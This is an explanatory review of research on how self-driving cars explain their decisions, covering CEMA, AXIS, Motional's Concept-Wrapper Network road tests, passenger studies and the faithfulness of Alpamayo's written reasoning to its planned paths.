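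These last two tests covered only the mechanistic explanations. The regression estimates how likely the lane change is given that vehicle 1 slows, which needn't depend on how often vehicle 1 slows. But the difference in mean travel time does, because changing lanes would save a lot of time on average if vehicle 1 slowed in nearly every simulation and almost none if it almost never slowed. Poor predictions could therefore affect CEMA's account of the car's purpose more than its account of the cause.

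### How people rated CEMA's explanations

For the user study, the researchers compared CEMA's explanations with good human-written ones from the HEADD dataset. Each of 200 people watched two of the four scenes and rated ten explanations of each on a five-point scale. Half of the participants saw CEMA's explanations in bold and learned that the car had generated them. The researchers' statistical model gives these average ratings for people with no experience of self-driving cars:

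| | CEMA's explanations | Human explanations |
|---|---|---|
| CEMA's in bold | 3.31 | 3.15 |
| Not marked | 3.09 | 3.10 |

CEMA's explanations scored about as well as the human ones, with no significant difference overall (p = 0.21). The paper's main text reports that CEMA scored significantly higher when its explanations were *not* marked as the car's, but the coefficients in the appendix, from which these averages come, show no advantage in that case. If CEMA had any advantage, it was among people who knew which explanations came from the car. As in the HEADD study, ratings differed far more between individual explanations than between CEMA and humans, with averages ranging from 1.8 to 4.1 for the lane-change scene.

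The same participants answered nine questions about their trust in self-driving cars, 101 of them before reading any explanations and 99 afterwards. Trust was 0.11 points higher in the second group, which the researchers report as a significant difference. The largest increase was in agreement that self-driving cars' decisions are predictable, from 3.10 to 3.33. However, the statistical model treated each person's nine answers as independent. Someone who thinks self-driving cars are reliable will probably also feel safe in one, so the study contains less evidence than the analysis implies, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

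Gyevnar and colleagues also suggest that CEMA's explanations may raise trust more than human ones, because people who rated CEMA's highly tended to trust self-driving cars more. But the participants read a mixture of both, so nobody can tell which kind affected their trust. People who already trusted self-driving cars may also have rated CEMA's explanations more generously.

Several participants said they would prefer the car to drive more cautiously. IGP2 often saves time by predicting what other drivers will do. At the junction, it took 7.2 seconds on average, compared with 12.9 for a version that always waited for oncoming traffic to pass. When a passenger asks why the car didn't stop there to give way, CEMA answers that stopping would have taken longer. This may accurately describe the planner's decision, but it is unlikely to reassure a nervous passenger.

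### Whether the difference in means is a causal effect

The formula for w_c comes from randomised trials. If doctors assign a drug by coin toss, the patients who receive it will on average resemble those who don't, so any difference in recovery between the two groups is probably due to the drug. In CEMA's simulations, by contrast, the planner decides whether to change lanes, and its choice may depend on the traffic.

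In the invented table, the ego vehicle mostly changes lanes when vehicle 1 slows. To measure the effect of the lane change, we should compare simulations in which vehicle 1 behaves the same way. Changing lanes saves 6 seconds when vehicle 1 slows and nothing when it doesn't. Vehicle 1 slows in half of the simulations, so the average saving is 3 seconds, twice what the formula gives.

The formula can even get the direction of an effect wrong. Suppose changing lanes cuts the time from 14 seconds to 12 when vehicle 1 slows, and from 10 to 9 when it doesn't. With the same pattern of lane changes, the mean is 11.25 seconds with a lane change and 11 without. CEMA would report that changing lanes made the journey longer, although it saved time whether or not vehicle 1 slowed.

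This problem may be small when CEMA explains IGP2. CEMA's simulations for finding a purpose start just before the action in question. IGP2 makes its first decision in a simulation using the scores of earlier simulations, before the other vehicles have moved along their newly drawn paths, so that decision is nearly independent of what those vehicles are about to do. But later decisions do depend on where the other vehicles have gone, and a lane change that comes later can still count as the action. The problem would persist throughout the simulation for a trained planner that reacts continuously to traffic. One remedy is to run simulations in pairs, one with the lane change and one without, using the same draw of the other vehicles' behaviour for both, and average the difference over many pairs.

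The computed purpose also depends on which alternatives the action is compared with. In the simulations without a lane change, the car may continue, stop or turn off the road. If it stops in many of them, changing lanes will seem to save time even on an empty road. CEMA's predecessor, XAVI, avoids this by comparing the action with one alternative that the passenger names. In *A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language*, Gyevnar, Tamborski and colleagues (2022) asked XAVI what would have happened if the car had gone straight on. Its usual answer was that the car would have reached its goal more slowly. In some runs, where the two vehicles started close together, its answer was that they would have collided. The purpose of the same lane change can therefore differ between runs, from saving time to preventing a crash.

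### Why the ranking depends on units

Reward components have different units, so their ranking depends on which units are chosen. In the invented table, changing lanes reduces the time by 1.5 seconds and increases sideways acceleration by 0.4 metres per second squared, so time ranks first. If the engineers had measured time in minutes, the difference would be 0.025 and sideways acceleration would rank first. The planner would have behaved the same, but CEMA would have given a different explanation.

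The explanation would also have been absurd, because being thrown sideways is not the purpose of a lane change. CEMA ranks components by how much the action changes them, for better or worse, so the highest-ranked one may be a drawback of the action instead of its purpose. Suppose a car stops at a crossing, and driving on would hit a pedestrian in 20% of simulations. Stopping lowers the collision rate by 0.2 and adds perhaps 4 seconds to the travel time. The delay would rank first because 4 is larger than 0.2, even though the car stopped to protect the pedestrian.

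Engineers could fix much of this with the planner's own weights. IGP2's total score is a weighted sum of its components, so multiplying each difference by its component's weight would put the differences in the units of the total score. An explanation could then cite as purposes only the components that improved the score, and mention the others as drawbacks. The weights also limit which purposes an explanation can truthfully cite. The code that Gyevnar and colleagues released with CEMA includes a safety term among the planner's reward weights but marks it as currently unused. That planner still avoids simulated collisions, but "to keep a safe distance" would not describe anything in its reward.

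### Planners that never calculated the reward

CEMA doesn't need access to the planner's internals. Gyevnar and colleagues point out that it can use any model that simulates what the vehicles might do next, including one trained on recordings of traffic. Engineers could therefore apply it to a network that only imitates human drivers. They would simulate the network's driving, measure the travel times themselves and perhaps find that its lane changes save time. CEMA would again produce the explanation "to reach the goal sooner", although the network had never compared travel times.

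The sentence would correctly describe what the lane change achieved, and it might justify the manoeuvre to a passenger. Engineers could test whether it also describes how the network makes decisions by simulating a scene in which the left lane is even slower than the right. A planner that scores travel time should stay in its lane, whereas an imitator might change lanes anyway, because the drivers in its training data usually moved out from behind a braking car. The mechanistic half of CEMA is safer to use with such a network, since it requires no rewards and describes only which traffic conditions make the manoeuvre more likely.

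A planner with a written reward also needs checking, because an action can improve a reward component that didn't determine the choice. Engineers can test whether a component mattered by removing it from the reward, as in the example of the pedestrians and the red light. XAVI was built to follow the IGP2 planner's search closely, but the XAVI paper acknowledges that it can't fully claim the explanations are faithful to IGP2 without a formal proof.

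### Software that records its own goals

Some programs store their goals in a form they can report directly. In a belief-desire-intention agent, programmers write the agent's goals, the facts it tracks and a set of plans, each with conditions for using it. A driving agent might hold the goal "avoid delay" and the belief "the car ahead is slowing", which together trigger the plan "change lanes". To explain the lane change, the agent looks up the goal and belief that triggered the plan. Michael Winikoff's *Debugging Agent Programs with Why? Questions* (2017) uses such questions to find faults. The explanation is faithful as long as that plan controlled the car, and it needs no simulations. However, programmers have to write the goals and plans by hand, which is hard for city traffic, and the stored belief may come from a perception network that remains unexplained.

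A system trained by reinforcement learning usually estimates one number for each action, Q, which is the total future reward it expects. With reward decomposition, engineers train it to estimate each component separately, so that

Q(s, a) = Q_time(s, a) + Q_comfort(s, a) + Q_collision(s, a)

where s is the situation and a is the action. Suppose changing lanes beats staying by 1.2 on time and 0.1 on collisions, but loses 0.3 on comfort (again, invented numbers). The car then prefers to change lanes by 1.0, mainly to save time. The components are all in units of reward and the comparison is with a particular alternative, so this method avoids two of CEMA's problems. It still reports only what the system expects, which may be wrong.

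Other methods report intended outcomes. While learning the value of each action (Q), the system also learns which situations it expects to reach afterwards, such as being past the slow car before the junction. Engineers have to record these situations during training, because many different futures can produce the same Q. A passenger may find the situations easier to picture than a list of scores, but has to work out which of them made the action worthwhile.

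### Letting a language model choose the simulations

While developing CEMA, five researchers also described the four scenes to ChatGPT and asked it to explain them. After repeated prompting, it identified the causes in the lane-change and merging scenes but not at the junction or the roundabout. Four of them have since built AXIS, in which a language model can test possible explanations in a simulator before answering. Unlike driving models that generate reasons as text, this language model doesn't drive the car.

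In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, the language model can remove a vehicle, add one, make a vehicle carry out a chosen manoeuvre, or look up what a vehicle was doing at a given time. After each simulation, it receives the result as text, including the reward components, and drafts an explanation. It can do this up to ten times. The two counterfactuals in its explanation of the lane change came from simulations in which the model forced the car to stay in its lane or prevented vehicle 1 from merging.

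Forcing a manoeuvre gives better evidence of its effects than waiting for the planner to choose it, because the planner's reasons for choosing it can't distort the comparison. But AXIS has no formula for selecting which results matter, so the language model selects them and can do so badly. For example, Llama 3.3 sometimes removed a vehicle it hadn't tested before and based its whole explanation on that last simulation.

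The researchers tested AXIS with five language models on ten driving scenes. Another language model, Claude 3.5, judged the explanations by comparing them with ones written by experts. Using the simulator raised every model's correctness score, for example from 3.59 to 4.23 out of 5 for o4-mini and from 3.00 to 3.23 for GPT-4.1. Part of this gain may come from selection, because the researchers used the AXIS draft that the judge had rated highest for correctness and appeal, while the models without a simulator had no series of drafts to choose from.

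AXIS did worst when other drivers behaved irrationally or when vehicles were hidden from view. The models never proposed simulating an irrational driver, apparently because they treated all drivers as rational. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The judge also used the explanations to predict the car's goal and its next action. With no explanation, it identified the goal 56% of the time. With AXIS, this rose to 73% for explanations from GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, but fell to 50% for those from DeepSeek-R1. Compared with explanations written without the simulator, AXIS explanations improved predictions of the next action for two models and worsened them for three. The percentages for individual models have standard errors of about 10 points, so many of the differences could be due to chance. The judge may also be a poor stand-in for a passenger, because it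 often marked explanations down for leaving out exact times and distances, which passengers probably don't want to hear.

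## Road and simulator tests of whether explanations help people predict the car

Someone in a self-driving car may have only a second or two to decide whether to take over. An explanation helps with that decision if it helps them predict what the car will do next. Researchers have more often asked drivers and passengers about trust and comfort. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) instead studied how explanations changed a driver's idea of how the car behaves. They installed an explanation system in a test car from the robotaxi company Motional, with a safety driver at the wheel. *Nature* published a later version of the work in September 2026.

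### How the Concept-Wrapper Network explains a decision

The car's planner is a neural network with two main stages. An encoder condenses sensor data into a list of numbers that summarises the scene, and a scoring layer uses this summary to rank possible paths. Motional's engineers trained the planner to score paths by how closely they resemble human driving, and the car follows the path with the best score. The encoder's numbers have no labels, so a driver would learn nothing from seeing them.

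The Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) adds a classifier between the encoder and the scoring layer. The classifier estimates whether each of a set of concepts, such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle", applies to the situation. The scoring layer has to use these estimates, so the car's decision depends on the concepts. The driver sees the same concepts on a display while the car is moving.

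According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled examples of driving scenes. They also trained it to copy the original planner's decisions, so that adding the concepts would not make the car drive worse. Momchil Tomov, a Motional engineer and one of the study's two senior authors, reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026) that CW-Net's driving performance was within 1% of leading planners'.

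In a much simplified example with invented numbers, a planner chooses between driving on and stopping. Let c be the classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, that the car is approaching a stopped vehicle.

score for driving on = 2 − 3c

score for stopping = 0

If c is 0.9, the score for driving on is −0.7 and the car stops. To test whether the concept caused the stop, an engineer can set c to 0.1 and change nothing else. The score for driving on is then 1.7, and the car doesn't stop.

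### What passing through the concepts guarantees

Tomov calls the explanations "causally faithful" because the concept estimates help to cause the decision. A saliency map doesn't have this property, because engineers draw it after the network has produced its output and the car would drive the same way without it. The same is true of a sentence that a separate language model writes about the car's behaviour.

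However, the driver sees only words in place of the numbers that the scoring layer receives. In the example, the car drives on if c is 0.6 and stops if c is 0.7. If the display shows every concept with an estimate above 0.5, the driver will see "approaching stopped vehicle" both times. The network could also learn to use these small differences to pass on information that the label doesn't mention, such as whether the road is wet. The message would then name only part of the cause.

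The design also doesn't guarantee that a concept means what its label suggests. An output called "close to cyclist" might also respond to people pushing prams. It would still influence the decision, but a driver who took the label literally would mispredict the car's behaviour near a pram. Several concepts can also apply at once, and a display that lists them all doesn't show which one determined the decision.

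Faithfulness is therefore separate from the classifier's accuracy, which is how often its estimates match the scene. A single accuracy figure can mislead when a concept is rare. If cyclists are nearby in one scene in a hundred, a classifier that never reports a cyclist is right 99% of the time. A safety driver needs to know what share of cyclists the classifier misses and how often it reports one that isn't there.

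The guarantee also covers only the planner that contains the concepts. CW-Net learned to imitate an earlier planner, and two planners with nearly the same overall performance can behave differently at a particular junction. An explanation from CW-Net is good evidence about the original planner only in scenes where the two agree. The guarantee also doesn't cover the car's other systems that can brake, which mattered in the road tests.

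### Parked vehicles, a traffic cone and a cyclist

Tomov describes tests on a private track and on public roads around Las Vegas. The tests show how an experienced driver can misunderstand a stop. The car used an older, experimental planner with known gaps, so its mistakes don't indicate how often Motional's current cars make similar ones.

In one case, the car stopped near parked vehicles. For this case, Kenny and colleagues used a different version of CW-Net, in which the concept classifier runs in parallel with the planner. The planner's decision doesn't have to pass through the concepts, so this version doesn't guarantee faithful explanations. A message about a stopped vehicle could describe the scene correctly even if that concept had no effect on what the car did. This case is therefore weaker evidence than the other two about why the car stopped, but drivers may still find the messages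 useful for prediction if they usually appear before a stop.

In another case, the car repeatedly stopped beside a traffic cone. The safety driver assumed the cone was the cause, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it, which ruled out the cone without any help from CW-Net. The CW-Net display then offered a better explanation, that the planner had registered a stopped vehicle ahead where there was none. Tomov says the planner was "hallucinating" the vehicle because of its past training data. The display supports the claim of hallucination by showing that the stopped-vehicle concept was active, but it can't show what in the training made it active.

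In Kenny and colleagues' third case, the car consistently stopped when it came near a cyclist, and the driver assumed that it was stopping for the cyclist. CW-Net's explanations indicated that the planner was not taking the cyclist into account. The planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and a backup safety system had braked when the car got too close.

The published accounts differ slightly on where the fault lay. MIT News reports that the model was not properly configured to detect the cyclist, whereas Tomov writes that the car detected the cyclist but the planner did not base its decisions on this. Both can be true if another part of the car's software detected the cyclist. In either case, the driver credited the planner with a decision it had not made.

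Tomov also writes that "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it". The cyclist case is a counterexample, since the car braked and no concept in the planner was responsible. The mismatch between the planner's concepts and the car's behaviour helped the driver. Someone who looked only for a concept to explain the stop would have found none, or picked a wrong one.

### Why "it stopped to avoid the cyclist" would have misled the driver

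Most people would say that the car made the third stop to avoid hitting the cyclist. In one sense they would be right, because engineers built the backup system to prevent collisions and it prevented one. The explanation also passes the usual counterfactual test, since the car would have driven on if the cyclist had not been there.

A driver who thinks that the planner is avoiding the cyclist will expect it to brake earlier when the car is going faster. A backup system may not do this. In an invented example, it brakes only when a cyclist is within 10 metres, and then slows the car by 8 metres per second every second. At 10 metres per second, the car needs 10² / (2 × 8) = 6.25 metres to stop, so it stops before reaching the cyclist. At 14 metres per second, it needs 12.25 metres and hits the cyclist. Each successful stop at the lower speed would have made the driver more confident that the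 car would also stop in time at 14 metres per second.

A driver who thought the planner was avoiding the cyclist would also overestimate how much protection remained. The car was already relying on its backup system each time it stopped, and if that had failed, only the driver could have prevented a collision. Tomov reports that the safety driver became more cautious around the cyclist after seeing the explanations, and that later analysis showed the caution was justified.

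An explanation that cited the road event would have misled the driver just as badly. "It stopped because there was a cyclist ahead" is also true, and also suggests that the planner had responded to the cyclist. The driver needed to know which part of the software had braked, which they could not have learned from either the purpose or the road event. The case therefore supports telling safety drivers about processes inside the software, but it gives no reason to prefer road events to purposes.

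An explanation that gives a purpose can still be accurate if it attributes the purpose to the right component. "The emergency system braked to prevent a collision, because the planner was going to drive on" would have given the driver the warning they needed. This explanation is longer than "close to cyclist", and to generate it the car would have to compare the planner's chosen path with the command that reached the brakes. It can do this when the planner and the emergency system are separate, as they were here.

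Nobody had told the driver that the car was stopping for the cyclist. The driver supplied that purpose, much as the people who described the animated blue car mentioned purposes when asked only what it did. If a car gives no explanation for its behaviour, people are likely to assume a purpose anyway, so designers who worry about misleading explanations also have to consider the ones drivers make up.

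### What purpose means for a planner that copies human driving

CW-Net's messages describe a mechanism in the software, though they are worded like reports of the car's beliefs. "Approaching stopped vehicle" is the name of an output inside a neural network, and it is a correct explanation because of that output's effect on the path scores. To a listener, it sounds like a statement of what the car believes is ahead, and the listener infers the goal of not hitting it.

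For the driver, this form has an advantage over citing events on the road. Beside the cone, "the planner registered a vehicle ahead" was true and let the driver predict another stop in the same place, whereas "it stopped because there is a vehicle ahead" was false. But the display leaves out "the planner registered". A safety driver who works with the system every week will understand what is missing, while a passenger might look for the vehicle, see none, and conclude that the display is broken.

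The goal that listeners infer is harder to justify. This planner scores how human a path looks, so its learned objective is to resemble human driving. As with other planners that imitate people, "it stopped to avoid a collision" may describe what Motional's engineers wanted, or how an observer would interpret the stop, without describing the planner's objective. An explanation based on that objective would be "it stopped because a person would have stopped", which most passengers would find unhelpful.

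The two descriptions lead to different predictions when people's driving habits are unsafe. For example, human drivers often follow the car in front too closely. Someone who believes the planner's goal is to avoid collisions will expect it to keep a generous gap, while someone who knows it scores paths on their likeness to human driving will be prepared for it to follow too closely. CW-Net's concepts would not settle which prediction is better, because they describe the situation the planner has registered, not why one path scores higher than another. Engineers would have to study the scoring layer to find out, for instance by varying the gap in simulation and recording how the scores change.

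### Whether people watching online learned the same lesson

The road test covered only a few stops with one experienced safety driver, so it could show that an explanation can correct a mistake but not how often this happens. Kenny and colleagues therefore also ran an online study with 120 people. Participants rated how much they agreed with the driver's mistaken belief about why the car had behaved as it did. Average agreement was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 without them.

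This large difference is consistent with people understanding the messages, but doubting a wrong belief is easier than making a correct prediction. A participant who sees "approaching stopped vehicle" when the car stops beside a traffic cone has an obvious reason to doubt that the cone caused the stop. They may still not know whether the car will stop again ten metres further on, or at the same spot the next day.

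According to MIT News, the published version includes larger online studies that used real driving situations from Las Vegas. The explanations significantly improved people's ability to predict what the car would do, which is the outcome that matters most for mental models. The participants were not experts, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on a safety driver's training. But they were watching a screen with nothing else to attend to, while someone behind the wheel has to read the display, watch the road and be ready to brake at the same time.

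These results show that reports of a planner's internal concepts can help people, but not that they help more than explanations of purpose would. The cone would be a good test case, because people who heard only "stopping to avoid a collision" would have to guess what the car was avoiding, and many would presumably guess the cone.

### Drivers who heard "Obstacle ahead"

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) reports the best-known early experiment on spoken explanations in cars. In a simulator, 64 university students drove for about half an hour in a car that braked automatically if a collision was imminent. About a second before it braked, a quarter of them heard "Car is braking", which the researchers called a "how" message. Another quarter heard "Obstacle ahead", the "why" message, which described an event on the road. A third group heard both in one sentence,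 and the rest heard nothing.

The researchers had told all the students that the car would brake automatically only for safety, so they already knew the purpose of the braking. The "why" message, "Obstacle ahead", told them only what had triggered the braking each time, which they couldn't have known in advance. The experiment therefore can't show whether drivers benefit from hearing a purpose.

Students who heard a "why" message, with or without the "how", rated the car as more intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable than those who didn't. Their combined ratings averaged 24.3, apparently out of 40, compared with 21.4 for the other students. Students who heard both messages reported the most negative feelings, such as anxiety and annoyance. The paper reports this result as F(1, 60) = 5.90 with p < 0.001, but that F value gives a p-value of about 0.02, so the evidence is weaker than reported.

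Koo and colleagues also recorded six measures of driving, including collisions, speeding and missed stop signs. Only one differed significantly between groups: how often the car strayed over the edge of the road. This happened 2.81 times on average for students who heard only "Car is braking", and 1.06 times for those who also heard the "why" message, "Obstacle ahead". The "why" message made no difference for students who were not told that the car was braking, so the paper's conclusion that "why" messages improve driving is only partly right. Even the difference in straying over the road edge would fall just short of significance after a standard correction for testing six measures.

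The researchers suggest that "Car is braking" on its own encouraged the students to leave the driving to the car. That may be true, but they didn't ask the students what they expected the car to do. They could have checked directly by asking, after a few automatic stops, whether the car would also steer round an obstacle. A student who wrongly said yes would have a mistaken mental model, which could explain the straying.

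The explanations drivers like best may not be the ones that make them safest. In *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, Wang tested 39 people in a simulator of a car that drives itself but may need its driver to respond. The drivers preferred more information, but they may have responded more slowly to road hazards when they got it. In Koo and colleagues' experiment, drivers found the combined message the least pleasant to hear but drove most steadily with it.

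### When the stated reason is wrong

Passengers can often check a car's explanation by looking out of the window. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the explanation doesn't match what passengers see. They showed 232 people videos of simulated drives, each in three versions with identical driving but different explanations. In one scene, the correct explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second version gave the wrong reason by changing the pedestrian to a cyclist. The third also got the action wrong, saying that the car was merging right when it was slowing down. The reasons were mostly road events like these.

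| Average rating out of 10, or share of answers | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

People lost confidence in the car's driving even when only the explanation had changed, which surprised Kaufman and colleagues. This was a sensible response if people assumed that the explanation came from the driving software. A car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may misjudge how fast the person will move, even if it brakes correctly this time. Losing confidence would be a mistake if the driving software had recognised the pedestrian and a separate program had chosen the wrong word, but a passenger can't tell which has happened.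 Each participant also saw all three versions of the same scene, which made the errors easy to notice and may have exaggerated their effect.

Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *A transparency paradox?*, tested whether vague explanations would prevent this loss of confidence in passengers. Thirty-nine people each took three rides of about four minutes in a virtual reality headset. The reasons given were again events on the road, such as "Stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane." On one ride, the explanations were precise and only one of 22 was wrong. On another, they were equally precise but half were wrong. On the third, vague terms such as "vehicle" and "road user" hid any errors. The car obeyed the rules and avoided collisions on every ride.

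Average anxiety on a seven-point scale was 3.93 when half of the explanations were wrong, 2.79 when nearly all were right and 2.81 when they were vague. Perceived safety was 3.86, 4.93 and 4.89 respectively, although the difference between the vague ride and the one with many errors was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that passengers prefer specific explanations when the car's perception is nearly perfect. Passengers' comments offer some support for this, since six people called the vague explanations unintelligible and nobody said this about the specific ones. The safety and anxiety ratings don't support it, because they were almost identical for the vague ride and the one where nearly all explanations were right.

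These passengers could not take control, so Omeiza and colleagues asked only whether they had felt like doing so. The feeling was weakest on the ride with vague explanations (2.79) and strongest on the ride with many errors (3.87). The vague explanations weakened the urge to take over by concealing the car's errors, and explanations by purpose could do the same. "Stopping to avoid a collision" is true whether the software has identified a pedestrian correctly or mistaken them for a cyclist, so it gives a passenger no way to notice the error, which is a serious drawback if that passenger may need to take over.

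### Showing that the car has noticed

Some of the benefit that researchers attribute to explanations may come from learning what the car has detected. Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023), in *What and When to Explain?*, tested passengers on real roads, using mixed reality to add graphics to their view. Showing what the car had detected raised passengers' trust, sense of safety and awareness of the situation without adding to their mental burden. The display gave neither a purpose nor a cause for the car's actions. Passengers may have worked out the reason from what the car had detected, as Malle's account of desires and beliefs would suggest.

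*When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, September 2026) tested whether and when a car should speak. Forty-one people took virtual reality rides while watching the road or using a phone. On some rides, the car immediately announced every event, such as a pedestrian crossing or an approaching emergency vehicle. On others, it followed the researchers' preset plan, announcing some events at once, others after 20 seconds and the rest not at all. The messages covered road events and trip progress.

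People rated the selective car as much less interrupting (2.14 against 3.71 out of 7) but also less useful (3.71 against 4.51). On average, they trusted its decisions about when to speak about as much as the other car's (4.96 against 4.95), but individuals differed strongly. Those who trusted self-driving cars before the experiment tended to prefer the selective car, while those who didn't preferred to hear everything (r = 0.79 for ratings of how appropriate the communication was).

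Participants' comments suggest why. Some saw no need for a message about a pedestrian they could see through the windscreen. Others treated the message as evidence of what the car had detected. One wrote that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event", and another was unsure whether the car had noticed the event "for the right reason". Watching the car stop did not remove these passengers' doubts, and the cyclist case on Motional's test drives shows that such doubts are reasonable.

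A spoken message would remove that doubt only if it came from the planner, the software that decides what the car does. Hamid and colleagues recorded their messages in advance and triggered them from a script, so each one matched what happened in the simulation. In a real car, engineers might connect the messages to the perception system, because that is the easiest place to get information about a nearby cyclist. Tomov reports that perception in Motional's car had detected the cyclist, so a car built that way could have announced "cyclist ahead" while its planner was preparing to drive on.

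## Driving models that write out their own reasons

A passenger who hears "cyclist ahead" can't tell whether the message came from the software that chose the car's path. Some recent vision-language-action models both plan the path and write the explanation, which seems to remove this doubt. In 2026, several groups of researchers, mostly using NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, tested whether the explanation gives the actual reason for the car's action.

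### How Alpamayo produces a sentence and a path

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that receives images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and sometimes a navigation instruction. The model first writes a short text, which NVIDIA calls a Chain of Causation, saying for example that the car is "nudging to the right to avoid construction barriers". It then produces a path of 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds. In NVIDIA's timing test, the whole process took 99 milliseconds, including 70 to write the text.

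A separate part of the model, the path decoder, works out the path. It can use the text and the model's internal record of the images and the car's motion, so the text can influence the path but doesn't have to. In Motional's Concept-Wrapper Network, by contrast, the planner's decision has to pass through the displayed concepts. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes looser designs that produce a text and a path from the same visual features without making the path depend on the text.

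The link between explanation and action is loosest when a separate language model explains what the car has already done, because the explanation can't affect the action. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) uses such a model to tell passengers why a simulated car hasn't followed a request, such as to go faster.

### Where the reasons come from

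Alpamayo learns to write reasons from 700,000 labelled video segments of driving. An annotator first watches the two seconds before a manoeuvre and marks anything that might have influenced it, such as a slowing car or a red light. They then watch the next six seconds, choose what the car did from a fixed list of decisions, and write a sentence linking the decision to what they marked. This order stops them from citing something the driver could not yet have seen. People labelled about a tenth of the data, and AI models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest by a similar procedure.

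An annotator knows what was visible and what the car did, but not why the driver did it. If a driver slows down to look for a house number while a cyclist is ahead, the annotator will probably write that the car slowed for the cyclist. In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) object that because annotators write such labels after the fact, training on them gives no direct evidence that a model's text influences its decisions. In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the labels in their dataset of 20,000 difficult driving clips from Motional's vehicles as explanations of observed decisions, not "recovered driver intentions".

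A model that only imitates these labels learns to write what an annotator would have written, so NVIDIA added a stage of reinforcement learning with three rewards. The first is another AI model's grade of how well the text matches the annotator's. The second comes from a simple program, which gives 1 if the action in the text matches the path and 0 otherwise. The third favours paths that stay close to the recorded one, avoid collisions and are smooth.

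NVIDIA tested these rewards on a small version of the model. After imitation alone, the score for consistency between text and path was 0.62. Rewarding only the quality of the text raised its grade from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the text then described the driving less well, and consistency fell to 0.53. When NVIDIA also rewarded consistency, it rose to 0.85.

This is good evidence that training can make a model's text match its path. But the consistency check covers only the action, not the reason for it. If the model writes "slow down for the red light" but slows down because of a pedestrian, the score is still 1.

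### Purposes and road events in the text

Many of the published texts pair an action with an event on the road. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side". This explanation is mechanistic, but it does not describe processes inside the software. Other texts are teleological, such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk". Some are both, such as "Keep lane to continue driving since no critical agent needs attention". The last example also cites an absence, which a saliency map cannot highlight.

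The purposes Alpamayo gives are mostly modest, such as yielding, getting past an obstacle or keeping a following distance. Their wording resembles that of NVIDIA's list of decisions, which defines a nudge as a move to increase clearance around a hazard. Alpamayo generates the kind of purpose that annotators gave in similar scenes, whereas CEMA computes a purpose by comparing simulated outcomes.

Huang and colleagues' dataset also includes counterfactuals, with other actions the car could have taken labelled as safe, suboptimal or unsafe. If a car braked for a pedestrian and driving on is labelled unsafe, the label shows what the braking prevented. Models trained on such labels could learn to write counterfactuals that reveal a purpose. However, the labels are judgements of risk, since nobody drove the alternatives. Software drafted the labels, and before any corrections, human experts agreed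 with 76% of the counterfactual labels and 85% of the labels explaining decisions.

### Whether the text matches the path

The simplest test of these texts is to compare them with the scene and the path. *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?* (2026) examined 300 outputs from Alpamayo-R1 in 100 scenarios. The text matched the scene only 42.5% of the time, and average consistency between text and path was 48.3%.

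Manalu and colleagues checked whether each model's path ended on the side, left or right, that its text had given. Alpamayo 1.5, a later version, wrote that it would move to one side in 155 scenes, but its path ended on that side in only 71. In AutoVLA, a research model that writes its text and path as one sequence, the two matched much more often, in 187 of 202 scenes on one set of recordings and 66 of 74 on another.

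Alpamayo's result is worse than chance, but the test may underrate the model. Its sideways moves include nudges round obstacles, which NVIDIA defines as temporary. A car that nudges left round a parked van and comes back may finish slightly to the right of where it started, especially on a bend. A comparison of end points would count this as a contradiction.

Timing can also produce a mismatch between the text and the driving. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that Alpamayo kept generating instructions to slow down after the car had already slowed to a crawl.

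Agreement between the text and the path doesn't show that the text influenced the path. When a pedestrian steps out, a model may write "stop for the pedestrian" and plan a stop because both respond to the same pixels.

### When the text and the path change together

The same problem affects the largest study of how Alpamayo's text and path vary. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), who both work at NVIDIA, ran Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 recorded scenarios, first with clean camera images and then with eight kinds of corruption: darkness, excessive brightness, light fog, heavy fog and four levels of noise. Across the 15,968 comparisons, the path moved by an average of 4.1 metres in the 10,525 where the text stayed the same word for word, and by an average of 21.8 metres in the 5,443 where the text changed.

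Each distance in the paper's formula is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps at all 64 points, so the typical gap between two paths is much smaller. If the gap were the same at every point, a distance of 21.8 metres would mean a gap of 21.8 / √64 = 2.7 metres, and 4.1 metres would mean about 0.5. The first distance is still 5.3 times the second, so a change in the text is a useful sign that the path has changed.

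Priyadershi and Frtunikj call the link correlational. Noise that hides the car in front can change both the text and the path without either affecting the other. Chance may also contribute, because Alpamayo chooses its words partly at random and starts each path from random numbers. If both use one sequence of random numbers, changing the length of the text changes which numbers the path starts from, even when every run begins at the same point in the sequence, as the researchers' runs did.

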